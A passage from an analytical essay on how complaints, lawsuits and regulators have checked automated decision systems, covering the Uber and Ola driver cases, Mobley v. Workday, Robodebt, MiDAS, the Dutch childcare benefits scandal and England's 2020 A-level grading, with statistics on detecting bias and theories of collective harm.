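In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court decided three contested cases. It found that Uber employees had taken part in deactivating drivers for suspected fraud, so Article 22 didn't apply. It ordered Ola to explain a fully automated decision to make deductions from a driver's earnings (Computer Weekly, *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*). According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. The court rejected the drivers' request for all their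 data as too general, but it ordered Ola to disclose anonymised passenger ratings and the data behind its fraud scores and earnings profiles (Eurofound, *Ola does not need to provide further information or data to drivers*).

The drivers won much more on appeal in April 2023. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. The deactivations were therefore automated decisions after all. The court found that other decisions in the cases were automated too, including how the companies allocated rides, calculated prices and scored drivers for fraud (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights*). It also held that trade secrecy didn't justify withholding what drivers needed to understand such decisions (Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court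 of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023)).

Only about a dozen drivers were parties to the three appeals, and not all of them received the explanations they had won. In October 2023, the District Court found that Uber had explained one dismissal adequately but had failed to comply with the order for two other drivers. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. The penalties were for failing to explain the dismissals and did not compensate the drivers for lost income.

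### From 171 drivers to an €825 million fine

A separate complaint from France led to a much larger penalty. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL) in 2020 on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The complaint went to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists three resulting fines: €10 million in 2023 for informing drivers poorly, €290 million in 2024 for sending data outside the EU, and €824.99 million in August 2026 for automated deactivations.

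The last fine concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers when it suspected fraud, for instance because they seemed to be taking detours to raise the fare. The authority also found that software had permanently removed some drivers with low ratings. Uber is appealing the fine. It denies ever automating permanent removals and says most suspensions were brief, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

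Uber considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. But collective complaints are most useful for small groups. At the earlier rate of one effective complaint per thousand people, 126 drivers acting separately would have about a 12 percent chance of producing one.

According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), Uber says it ended the practices years ago and now provides human review and a way to dispute decisions. The drivers' lawsuits and complaints began in 2020, so they may well have contributed to these changes. The fine came too late to have caused them. The Amsterdam appeal is a reason to check what Uber's human reviewers actually do.

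The drivers receive nothing from the fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. Other platform workers may gain more from the EU's Platform Work Directive, which requires a human to decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

### Mobley v. Workday

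The largest current test of AI in hiring is an American lawsuit against Workday, whose recruiting software many big employers use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none of them, and that some rejections came within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026)). Judge Rita Lin rejected his claim of intentional discrimination but let him argue that the software disadvantages protected groups, whatever its makers intended.

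In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action that applicants could choose to join. Its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that all the applicants share one central question, whether the system has a worse effect on people over 40. They could pursue that question together even though their qualifications differed and employers gave the system's recommendations different weight.

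That certification let the lawyers notify applicants who were at least 40 and had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 that its software might have scored them. These applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join (KCCR's *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software*), and more than 15,000 did. Workday had speculated that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million were eligible, about 0.015 percent joined.

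The claimants also obtained some evidence. In July 2025, Lin ordered Workday to list the customers using HiredScore, one of its AI products (Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025)). The claimants' lawyers had a customer list by October but had sent no subpoenas to employers by January. In her *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" and questioned whether they could adequately represent the group.

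In May 2026 a second judge refused the claimants the most useful evidence, Workday's own tests for bias. The tests were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The claimants also couldn't get the employers' applicant data from Workday, because Workday had no legal right to demand it from its customers. They did get reports on the make-up of Workday's workforce, since the company uses the same tools to hire its staff.

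Duane Morris, a law firm that defends employers, concludes from this ruling that companies should have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay confidential (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). This is sensible for a company facing a lawsuit but bad for oversight. Workday can tell the public that it rigorously tests its products, as it did in a statement quoted in Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026), without showing applicants what the tests found.

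In June 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. In September the claimants asked her to certify nationwide classes. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people, and that the claimants' expert didn't analyse age because the data contained no ages.

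It may be possible to work around the missing ages. Lin's 2025 order mentions an age discrimination case against Google in which the court had the parties use graduation dates to help identify older applicants. Workday also argues that applicants report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison is weak evidence, because most applications fail anyway. Workday's customers made about one job offer for every 13 applications in 2024.

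Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software disadvantages older applicants.

### European actions against AI and profiling

European groups have begun using collective actions against AI, with mixed results. noyb gained approval in late 2024 to bring actions under the Representative Actions Directive. In May 2025 it demanded that Meta stop its plan to train AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts and threatened to seek a court order and possibly damages.

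A German consumer organisation had already asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta's plan. On 23 May 2025, the court refused in urgent proceedings, finding on a preliminary assessment that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training. Training began days later. Speed matters in such cases because removing someone's data from a trained model is much harder than keeping it out.

The Dutch foundation SOMI sued TikTok and X in Berlin in 2025 over their profiling of users, relying partly on the AI Act. In an earlier case, the Amsterdam District Court ruled in March 2023 that Facebook had unlawfully used Dutch users' data for advertising for almost ten years. The court issued only a declaration and awarded no compensation.

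### Two liability directives, one withdrawn

Every group in this section had trouble getting evidence. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make this easier. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it, even before the injured person sued. If the injured person proved that the defendant was at fault, the court could in some cases have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

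The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. EU countries must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

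The court also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules would help a patient whose AI-controlled insulin pump delivered the wrong dose, but not someone who was refused a loan. The directive allows compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and lost or corrupted personal files. It excludes purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy, which are the usual harms from scoring and screening software. The withdrawn proposal could have covered some of these harms where national law already allowed a claim.

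### Who gains from a settlement

Lawyers and funders can have good reasons to settle a case on terms that are poor for the claimants. Suppose the funder in the earlier example backs 15,000 claimants and must still spend €500,000 before judgment. Its quarter of the expected award is worth €675,000, so continuing should earn it €175,000 after that spending. If the bank instead settles now for €1 million, the funder gets €250,000 and the claimants get €50 each, although they could expect an average of €135 each from continuing.

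Settlements of group claims in the US and the Netherlands need a judge's approval, which guards against the worst deals. But judges mainly examine whether a deal is fair to the group, and a bank can pay a fair sum without anyone testing its model. Many cases end before trial, including the class action over Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for reclaiming welfare payments.

The Clearview AI settlement shows how far claimants' interests can diverge from the goals of oversight. The company built a facial recognition database from billions of photos copied from the internet, and it had too little money to pay a large award. In 2025 a federal judge in Illinois approved a deal that gave class members a 23 percent stake in Clearview, then worth about $52 million, so they now profit if the business grows. More than 20 state attorneys general objected, partly because the deal didn't restrict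 what Clearview does, although an earlier settlement had placed limits on selling to private companies.

Claimants can ask for changes to the system as well as money. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, was turned down for a flat after SafeRent's software gave her a low score. She and others sued in 2022, alleging that the scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants who used housing vouchers, partly because the software did not account for the vouchers' value. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million. It also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders nationwide for five years unless independent experts validated the score. The agreement protects tenants who never joined the case, though no court ruled on whether the old score was discriminatory.

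## Did complaints stop the large failures of automated government?

Governments in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan each used software that helped them demand money from tens or hundreds of thousands of people who owed nothing, or much less than the government claimed. People objected early in all three places, and some proved they were right long before the government changed course.

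| | Robodebt (Australia) | MiDAS (Michigan) | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| System began | July 2015 | October 2013 | 2013 |
| Early official finding of fault | Tribunal rulings from 2016 | Judge's ruling in April 2014 | Ombudsman's report in August 2017 |
| Practice ended | November 2019 | August 2015 | 2019 to 2020 |
| Compensation beyond refunds | 2022, with more due by 2028 | Settlement approved in 2024 | Mostly from 2021 |

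Only the Dutch system used AI in the usual sense. Its model learned from past cases to choose which applications to check. Robodebt calculated averages, and MiDAS followed fixed rules. A federal judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

The two simpler systems are still good evidence about complaints against AI. Complaints about them failed after people had shown that a decision was wrong, and what an agency does at that point depends more on its staff and legal duties than on its software. Simple systems are also easier to challenge, because anyone with old payslips could check an average, while a refused loan applicant can't check a scoring model.

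### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Department of Human Services launched Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits. People's entitlements depended on their earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The software spread each total evenly over the period and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost his job, and truthfully reported no income while he claimed benefits in the second half. Spread over 26 fortnights, his pay comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden A$13,000.

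The department then asked him to explain the discrepancy, and if he didn't, he owed a debt. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so he might need payslips from an employer that had since closed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that disadvantage, disability or distress kept some people from answering the letters.

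The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026), which approved the latest compensation.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, told officials they doubted that averaging was consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention any legal risk.

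### 424 cases at the tribunal

In 2016, people began winning appeals at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five rulings explaining why Robodebt was unlawful. In the Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister describing the later public inquiry said the tribunal had rejected averaging in at least 424 cases.

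That is about one case for every thousand people the government pursued. Each ruling settled only the case before the tribunal, and the department went on averaging everyone else's income. That many cases would have been plenty if a single ruling had led to a correction for everyone.

The department could do this quietly because the tribunal didn't publish rulings at this first level. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal would have made the cases public. The department didn't appeal. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

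A government appeals manager told the robodebt inquiry that she hadn't read the key ruling. The tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year, she said, and even a branch of 400 people couldn't read them all (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)). The workload description is fair, but a branch that only handles appeals one at a time will never notice that hundreds of them concern the same fault.

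Other channels were no more effective. The Ombudsman reported on the scheme in 2017, but the Royal Commission found that deception involving the Department of Social Services had influenced the report. It also found that Alan Tudge, then the minister for human services, had discouraged criticism by using benefit recipients' information in the media.

### Two women sue

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, took the government to the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The department recalculated her debt of about A$4,000, cut it to zero and argued that the court had nothing left to decide.

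Her lawyers then found a client whose case the government couldn't end as easily. The department had seized Deanna Amato's tax refund to pay a debt she didn't owe. After she sued in June 2019, it gave the money back, but it still owed her interest, so the court still had a dispute to decide. Defending these cases led the government to ask its Solicitor-General whether averaging was lawful, and in September he advised that it wasn't. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, and on the 27th it conceded Amato's case.

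An individual claim helped to end Robodebt, more than four years after it began and 32 months after Carney's first ruling. The claim depended on a legal aid organisation that was looking for a test case, and on a small sum of interest that the department had overlooked.

A class action, filed that same month, settled for A$112 million in 2021, on top of refunds. The lawyers agreed to that sum without seeing many of the documents that the Royal Commission later made public. Those documents supported a much more serious claim, that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. Two members of the group tried to reopen the settlement, and the government agreed to pay up to A$475 million more. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered for a share, so the average share is at most A$3,800. The last individual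 payments are due by the end of July 2028.

### MiDAS and the unanswered questionnaire

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes how it worked:

1. The software looked for discrepancies between employers' records and workers' claims, and sent the worker a questionnaire when it found one.
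2. It treated anyone who didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, as having committed fraud on purpose. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the person also indicated that any error was unintentional.
3. It sent notices demanding the money and a penalty of up to four times as much.
4. If nobody appealed within 30 days and the person didn't pay, it intercepted tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from wages.

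Patti Jo Cahoo didn't answer a questionnaire the agency posted to her online account. She got a bill for $34,475, of which only $7,095 was the alleged overpayment. A consulting company had advised the agency to have an examiner review the software's recommendations, but in many cases the agency didn't.

On 29 April 2014 a judge threw out the accusation against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, and blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". Kester had correctly told the agency that he had quit his job, but the software hadn't taken this into account. Other judges made similar findings that summer, according to *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press investigation reprinted by Government Technology. One wrote that MiDAS couldn't read the information people had supplied.

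The agency lost these cases but kept the software running. By April 2015, more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge (FOX 17, *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*, 2016). Appealing didn't reliably protect people while they waited. Grant Bauserman protested on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency seized his tax refund in June 2015, before resolving his protest. In September it declared the accusation "null and void" and later repaid him (Michigan Supreme Court, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, 2022).

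In April 2015 the Sugar Law Center, a legal advocacy group, joined several individuals and the car workers' union in suing the agency, Michigan Public (2015) reported. On 7 August, within four months of the lawsuit, the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases by itself. More than a year of individual rulings hadn't achieved this. Local journalists were also putting pressure on the agency, so the lawsuit may not have been the only reason for the change.

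### What happened to those who never appealed

Michigan then did something that American health insurers haven't done with their refusals. It reviewed the cases of people who hadn't appealed.

The best-known figure, that 93 percent of the fraud findings were wrong, comes from a first batch of cases that the computer decided alone (Michigan Public's *State review* (2016)). The final figures are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

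| Fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Reversed in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer, no appeal | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then handled by an investigator, no appeal | 22,589 | 44% |
| Resolved through an appeal | 4,955 | Outside the review |

The agency reversed about 44,000 (70 percent) of the 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. Only about 7 percent of all cases had gone through an appeal. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected about 10 percent of the wrong findings. If judges had overturned 41 percent of the appealed findings, the rate at which they changed the agency's decisions generally in 2015–16, appeals would have corrected about 4 percent.

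This gives less reason to hope that people with good cases will come forward. In most of the reversed cases, the accusation of fraud was wrong but the person had still been overpaid by mistake, so this doesn't mean that 70 percent of these people were owed money.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a batch of cases in which 72 percent of the reversals involved wages that the agency had averaged over a whole quarter. Similar averaging also caused errors in Australia.

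The agency refunded more than $20.8 million. Compensation for lost homes, ruined credit and bankruptcies came much more slowly. Michigan's Supreme Court first had to decide whether people could sue the state for damages, and in July 2022 it ruled four to three that they could. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court approved $20 million for about 3,000 people in January 2024, nearly nine years after the litigation began. Cahoo's separate lawsuit was less successful, because the court refused to let it proceed as a class action and an appeals court held in 2023 that two of the agency's supervisors were immune.

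The fix didn't fully last either. In 2017 the agency settled the Sugar Law Center's case and promised, among other things, to keep delaying collection while a fraud appeal was pending. But in 2022 a judge ordered it to stop collecting alleged overpayments before review was complete, Michigan Public (2022) reported. The fault was much the same, though the later dispute wasn't limited to fraud accusations.

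### Dutch parents lose in court

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked some of them afterwards. From 2013 a self-learning model gave applications a risk score, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones without knowing why they had scored high. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether applicants were Dutch citizens as a factor, and considered this discriminatory.

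An all-or-nothing rule ruined families, while the model only influenced whom officials checked. A parent who received €10,000 could have to repay all of it if she couldn't prove that she had paid the last €500 of her own share of the costs. Officials also investigated whole groups, and in 2014 they stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven.

Parents objected, often waited a long time for an answer, and went to court. They mostly lost there because the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. This was worse than the Australian tribunal's unpublished rulings, because each defeat at the Council of State confirmed the rule and made it harder for other parents to challenge. The Council later acknowledged that it had kept to its strict position for too long.

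Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented many of the Eindhoven parents, could see from their files that the tax authority was treating them as a group. In March 2017 one of the authority's legal advisers wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. That August the National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion about 232 families and also recommended compensation. The authority didn't follow the advice, and the memo did not become public until 2020.

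The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws began covering the story in 2018. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing ministers on unresolved questions. The junior finance minister resigned in December 2019. A year later a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021.

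The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of nationality data and €3.7 million in 2022 for a secret fraud blacklist. By then the practices had ended, and the fines moved money from one part of the state to another. The government offered wronged parents at least €30,000 each and has recognised roughly 40,000 of them, though many have waited years for a full assessment of their losses.

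### Giving in is cheap

An agency that loses an individual case has to choose between correcting only that decision and correcting all similar ones. Robodebt's figures show why correcting only the one is tempting.

The government claimed an average of about A$4,070 from each person (A$1.763 billion divided by 433,000). If the 424 tribunal cases involved debts of that size, giving up all of them cost the government about A$1.7 million, a thousandth of the total it was claiming. If appealing one of the rulings had carried just a 1 percent chance of ending the scheme, the expected loss would have been 1 percent of that total, or A$17.6 million, about ten times as much.

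Nobody has shown that officials made this calculation, but a department that simply avoids trouble in each case will behave the same way without it.

Three conditions made this possible in Australia. The burden of proof was on the person accused, so most people paid or gave up before they reached the tribunal. The rulings weren't public, so one person's victory didn't help the next person. And the department had no effective duty to appeal a ruling or apply it to everyone. Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations are meant to stop officials from ignoring tribunal decisions again. The groups that challenged SyRI avoided the problem by contesting the legislation itself, so the government couldn't end the case by dropping one person's debt.

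Complaints that failed to stop a system often proved useful later. The tribunal rulings made it hard for Australian officials to say that nobody had told them, which strengthened the claim behind the 2026 settlement. In Michigan, journalists used appeal decisions like Kester's to show that the agency should have known about the fault more than a year before it acted. Steve Gray, who had exposed the system's flaws as an advocate for claimants, was appointed to run the agency in 2019 (Bridge Michigan). Dutch parents supplied the files that a lawyer, and then reporters and members of parliament, used to piece together what had happened.

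| Test | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people know? | They knew about the debt, but often not how the department had calculated it | Many found out only after the deadline for an appeal | They knew about the demand, but not why officials had picked them |
| Could they get evidence? | Only if they still had old payslips | Some had documents that the software couldn't read | Barely: in 2019 some parents received files with most of the text blacked out |
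| Did someone correct the decision? | Yes, for many who reached the tribunal | Often, after months | Rarely before 2019 |
| Did it change the system for others? | Only after the test cases | Only after the group lawsuit | Only after pressure from the press and parliament |

### Four days in August

Choosing three scandals biases the evidence against complaints. If an agency fixes its software after the first ten letters, no one holds an inquiry. There may be many such cases, but nobody has counted them.

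One well-documented fast correction came in 2020, after the pandemic forced England to cancel its school-leaving exams, the A-levels. Teachers predicted each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then adjusted the grades with a statistical model that relied heavily on each school's past results and did not use machine learning. A strong pupil could lose a top grade because pupils at her school had rarely earned one before. Grades in small classes stayed closer to the teachers' predictions, and this tended to favour private schools.

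Pupils got their results on 13 August. About 39 percent of the grades were lower than the teachers had predicted. Pupils protested in the streets and wrote to their members of parliament, and at least one began preparing a legal challenge. On 17 August the government backed down and said every pupil would receive the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher.

This passed all four tests in less than a week, and it helped pupils who had never complained. But the official appeals procedure contributed almost nothing. Only schools could appeal on a pupil's behalf, and only on narrow grounds. Ofqual published extra rules for appeals on the Saturday and withdrew them the same day.

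The circumstances were also unusually good for complaining. Hundreds of thousands of people received their results on the same morning, could find out what their teachers had predicted, and stood to lose university places within days if nothing changed. Scotland had already reversed its own grades on 11 August, which gave ministers a precedent. By contrast, people pursued under Robodebt got their letters at different times over four years, and many were ashamed of owing money. Someone rejected by a bank's scoring model is in much the same position as the people who got those letters.

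The speed of the change also caused problems. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose from about 25 percent in 2019 to about 38 percent, and some universities had more qualified applicants than places. Teachers' predictions had originally been adjusted because they were generous, but hardly any pupils complained that their grades were too high.

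## Which AI harms leave nobody able to complain?

The English pupils could see their grades, and people pursued under Robodebt at least had a letter demanding money. Some harms leave nobody with such evidence. Sometimes the law gives no one a claim. A legislature can change that by letting more people complain, but this doesn't help if none of them can see the harm.

### Two extra refusals in a hundred

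Suppose the bank's model rejects loan applications from 10 percent of men and 12 percent of women with similar finances. If the bank decides 100,000 applications a year, half of them from women, it rejects 1,000 more women each year than it would at the men's rate.

Each woman knows only her own result. Even if she learned about the gap, she couldn't tell whether it had affected her. If the bank had refused women at the same rate as men, it would still have refused ten of every twelve women it turned down, so the chance that the gap explains why she was refused is only about one in six.

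Refusal rates also vary by chance, so finding the gap means comparing many applicants. Statisticians often want a test that reports a gap only 5 percent of the time when none exists, and finds a real one 80 percent of the time (its "power"). The number of people this takes in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. For rates of 10 and 12 percent, that is 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,800 men and 3,800 women.

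| Refusal rates in the two groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 |
| 10% and 11% | about 14,700 |

If 100 men and 100 women compared their letters, the test would find the gap only about 7 percent of the time. In more than a third of such comparisons, the women would have no more refusals than the men.

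A regulator with many complaints is hardly better off. It can't calculate a refusal rate, because people whose loans the bank approved don't complain. The number of complaints can also be misleading. Suppose the bank refuses 5,000 men and 6,000 women. If 6 percent of those men and 5 percent of those women complain, the regulator receives 300 complaints from each group.

The bank itself could run the test on about a month's applications. A gap would be a good reason to investigate, though it wouldn't prove discrimination, because the two groups' finances might differ in ways the bank hadn't measured. Even the bank may lack data on ethnicity or religion, because the GDPR restricts collecting it.

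An applicant can sometimes detect discrimination on her own. If the model uses sex directly, asking whether her score would change if she were a man could reveal it. But if the model instead penalises career breaks, which women take more often, changing "female" to "male" would leave her score the same. She could ask about her career break and learn that it had counted against her, but not how many more women than men it affected.

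### Who would put the files together?

Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Edwards and Veale (2018) wrote in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that bias may become apparent only when someone looks at "the corpus of users as a whole". Many people using their explanation rights at once might reveal it, but Edwards and Veale doubted that people who already struggle with one request could organise a joint investigation. They thought that mainly journalists and insiders used access requests effectively.

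Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the right to an explanation becomes an empty formality, like agreeing to a privacy policy. People would believe the law had dealt with unfair software when little had changed.

In *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove extends this argument to all the organisations that hold a person's data. He cites an estimate that reading every relevant privacy notice would take more than 200 hours a year. Records keep changing, so people would also have to repeat their requests. Even someone with enough time couldn't predict what companies might later infer from the data.

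The argument about time is weaker now that AI tools can read notices, send requests and compare the replies. A service that handled loan applications for many thousands of people might even collect results from 3,800 men and 3,800 women at one bank. It would need to record approvals as well as refusals, and its users might not be typical of the bank's customers. But it could do much of the organising that Edwards and Veale thought unrealistic.

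### Adam's tattoo and Ben's detention

Software built with one person's data can also harm someone else. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, imagines a company that trains software to recognise gang tattoos. In one version, the company uses an FBI database of prisoners' tattoos, including Adam's, without his consent. A right to refuse would protect Adam and also help Ben, a stranger with the same tattoo whom the police later detain because of the software.

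In the other version, Adam has left his gang and regrets joining it. He posts a picture of his tattoo on a website for enthusiasts and labels it as a gang sign, hoping to help identify other members. The company then buys the website. Adam is happy with how the company uses his picture, so he has nothing to complain about, but Ben is in just as much trouble as in the first version.

Viljoen calls Adam's relationship with the company "vertical" and his relationship with Ben "horizontal". She criticizes data law for focusing on the vertical relationship and largely ignoring the horizontal one. Ben could contest his own detention and, in Europe, ask what data the police hold on him, but he couldn't withdraw Adam's picture or object to the company learning from it.

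Solove finds a similar problem with the right to delete data. In the board game Clue, players identify the murderer by ruling out the other characters. If a company's records list everyone except Colonel Mustard as innocent, deleting Mustard's file doesn't hide his guilt. To protect him, the company would also have to change the records of the other characters, who would object to becoming suspects again.

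Viljoen wants democratic institutions to decide which uses of data are acceptable, with equality as one of the standards. Those institutions could consider Ben's interests before the company builds anything. But a public body might still approve the tattoo software because it expects the software to reduce crime, and Ben would then need an individual right to challenge his detention. Her example is a good argument for adding collective decisions to individual rights, but a weaker argument for replacing those rights.

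### Elections and other shared goods

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of harm. When a biased facial recognition system leads to discrimination against a Black man, he suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to everyone in the affected group. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everybody shares, including people the system never scans. In this case, that interest is living in a society that treats people equally.

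Societal harm can go beyond the sum of individual harms, as in an election. Suppose 10 million people vote for one of two candidates, and an AI-driven campaign misleads 1 percent of them into switching to its candidate. The margin moves by 200,000 votes, which is enough to reverse a close result. The 100,000 people who switched may think they changed their own minds. The other 9.9 million may get a different government, although the campaign didn't change their votes and may never have used their data.

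Smuha gives three reasons why individual rights work badly here:

- People often can't notice the harm or prove its cause, which she calls the knowledge gap problem.
- Under the threshold problem, the harm to each person is too small to justify the cost of a challenge.
- The egocentrism problem arises when people consent to a practice because they gain something from it, even though it harms others.

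The harm may also take years to appear and involve many organisations, so a complainant might not know whom to accuse. Smuha's argument doesn't depend on how many votes such campaigns change, which is a difficult question.

Researchers have trouble seeing these effects too. Edwards and Veale describe how volunteers used a browser tool called WhoTargetsMe to record the political ads they received during a British general election. The volunteers weren't representative of voters, so researchers couldn't tell from their records which ads everyone else saw.

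A harmful practice may also be legal. In *Collective Societal Risks*, Heidi Lund of Sweden's National Board of Trade argues that EU rules mainly cover illegal content, technical risks and clear harm to individuals. Lawful rankings and recommendations can gradually change how millions of people behave without falling into any of these categories. She wants regulators to recognise such risks under existing laws, with better access to data and stronger supervision, and doesn't propose new legislation.

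### Rights that don't require a victim

Environmental law shows that a right to complain need not depend on personal harm. Smuha describes three rights under the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty on environmental decisions. People can request environmental information from public authorities without giving a reason, comment on decisions about matters such as planned projects, and challenge unlawful decisions in court. She proposes similar rights for AI in public services, so that a resident who had never claimed a benefit could still challenge a welfare agency for skipping a required impact assessment.

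Letting people complain without showing that they were personally harmed would help in cases like SyRI, where people didn't know the system had flagged them. Article 85 of the AI Act comes close to this, but a complainant still has to find grounds to suspect a breach. That is harder than with a polluted river, where a resident can test the water herself, because she has no similar way to check a welfare agency's decisions. Smuha acknowledges that AI's effects on society are less visible and measurable than an oil spill, which makes the right to information especially important. That right would need to cover systems that agencies buy from private companies, as she recommends.

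### When the first complaint comes too late

Oversight through complaints accepts that some people will be harmed before a fault is found. If ten applicants lose €300 each before a bank repairs its model, the total loss is €3,000. The same approach makes no sense when even one instance of the harm would be unacceptable. For example, an AI model might help someone make a biological weapon, or its developers might lose control of it. Nobody could complain of an injury until after such a disaster, when there could be millions of victims and no court or regulator could undo the damage.

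The prospect of lawsuits might still make a company careful, but this deterrent is limited by what the company can pay. A company with €100 billion in assets could pay at most a tenth of the cost of a disaster that caused €1 trillion in damage. Smaller incidents might give some warning, and people harmed by them could complain, but a disaster could happen without any smaller incident before it.

### What an outsider can know about a frontier model

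Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, also cause ordinary grievances. Holmen could complain about ChatGPT because he had read its false story about him. Members of the public who worry about a model's dangerous capabilities or its behaviour inside a laboratory have much less information on which to base a complaint.

| What someone might allege | Evidence they would need | Who usually has it |
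|---|---|---|
| The model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon | Tests without the usual safeguards, with specialists judging the answers | The developer and the evaluators it works with |
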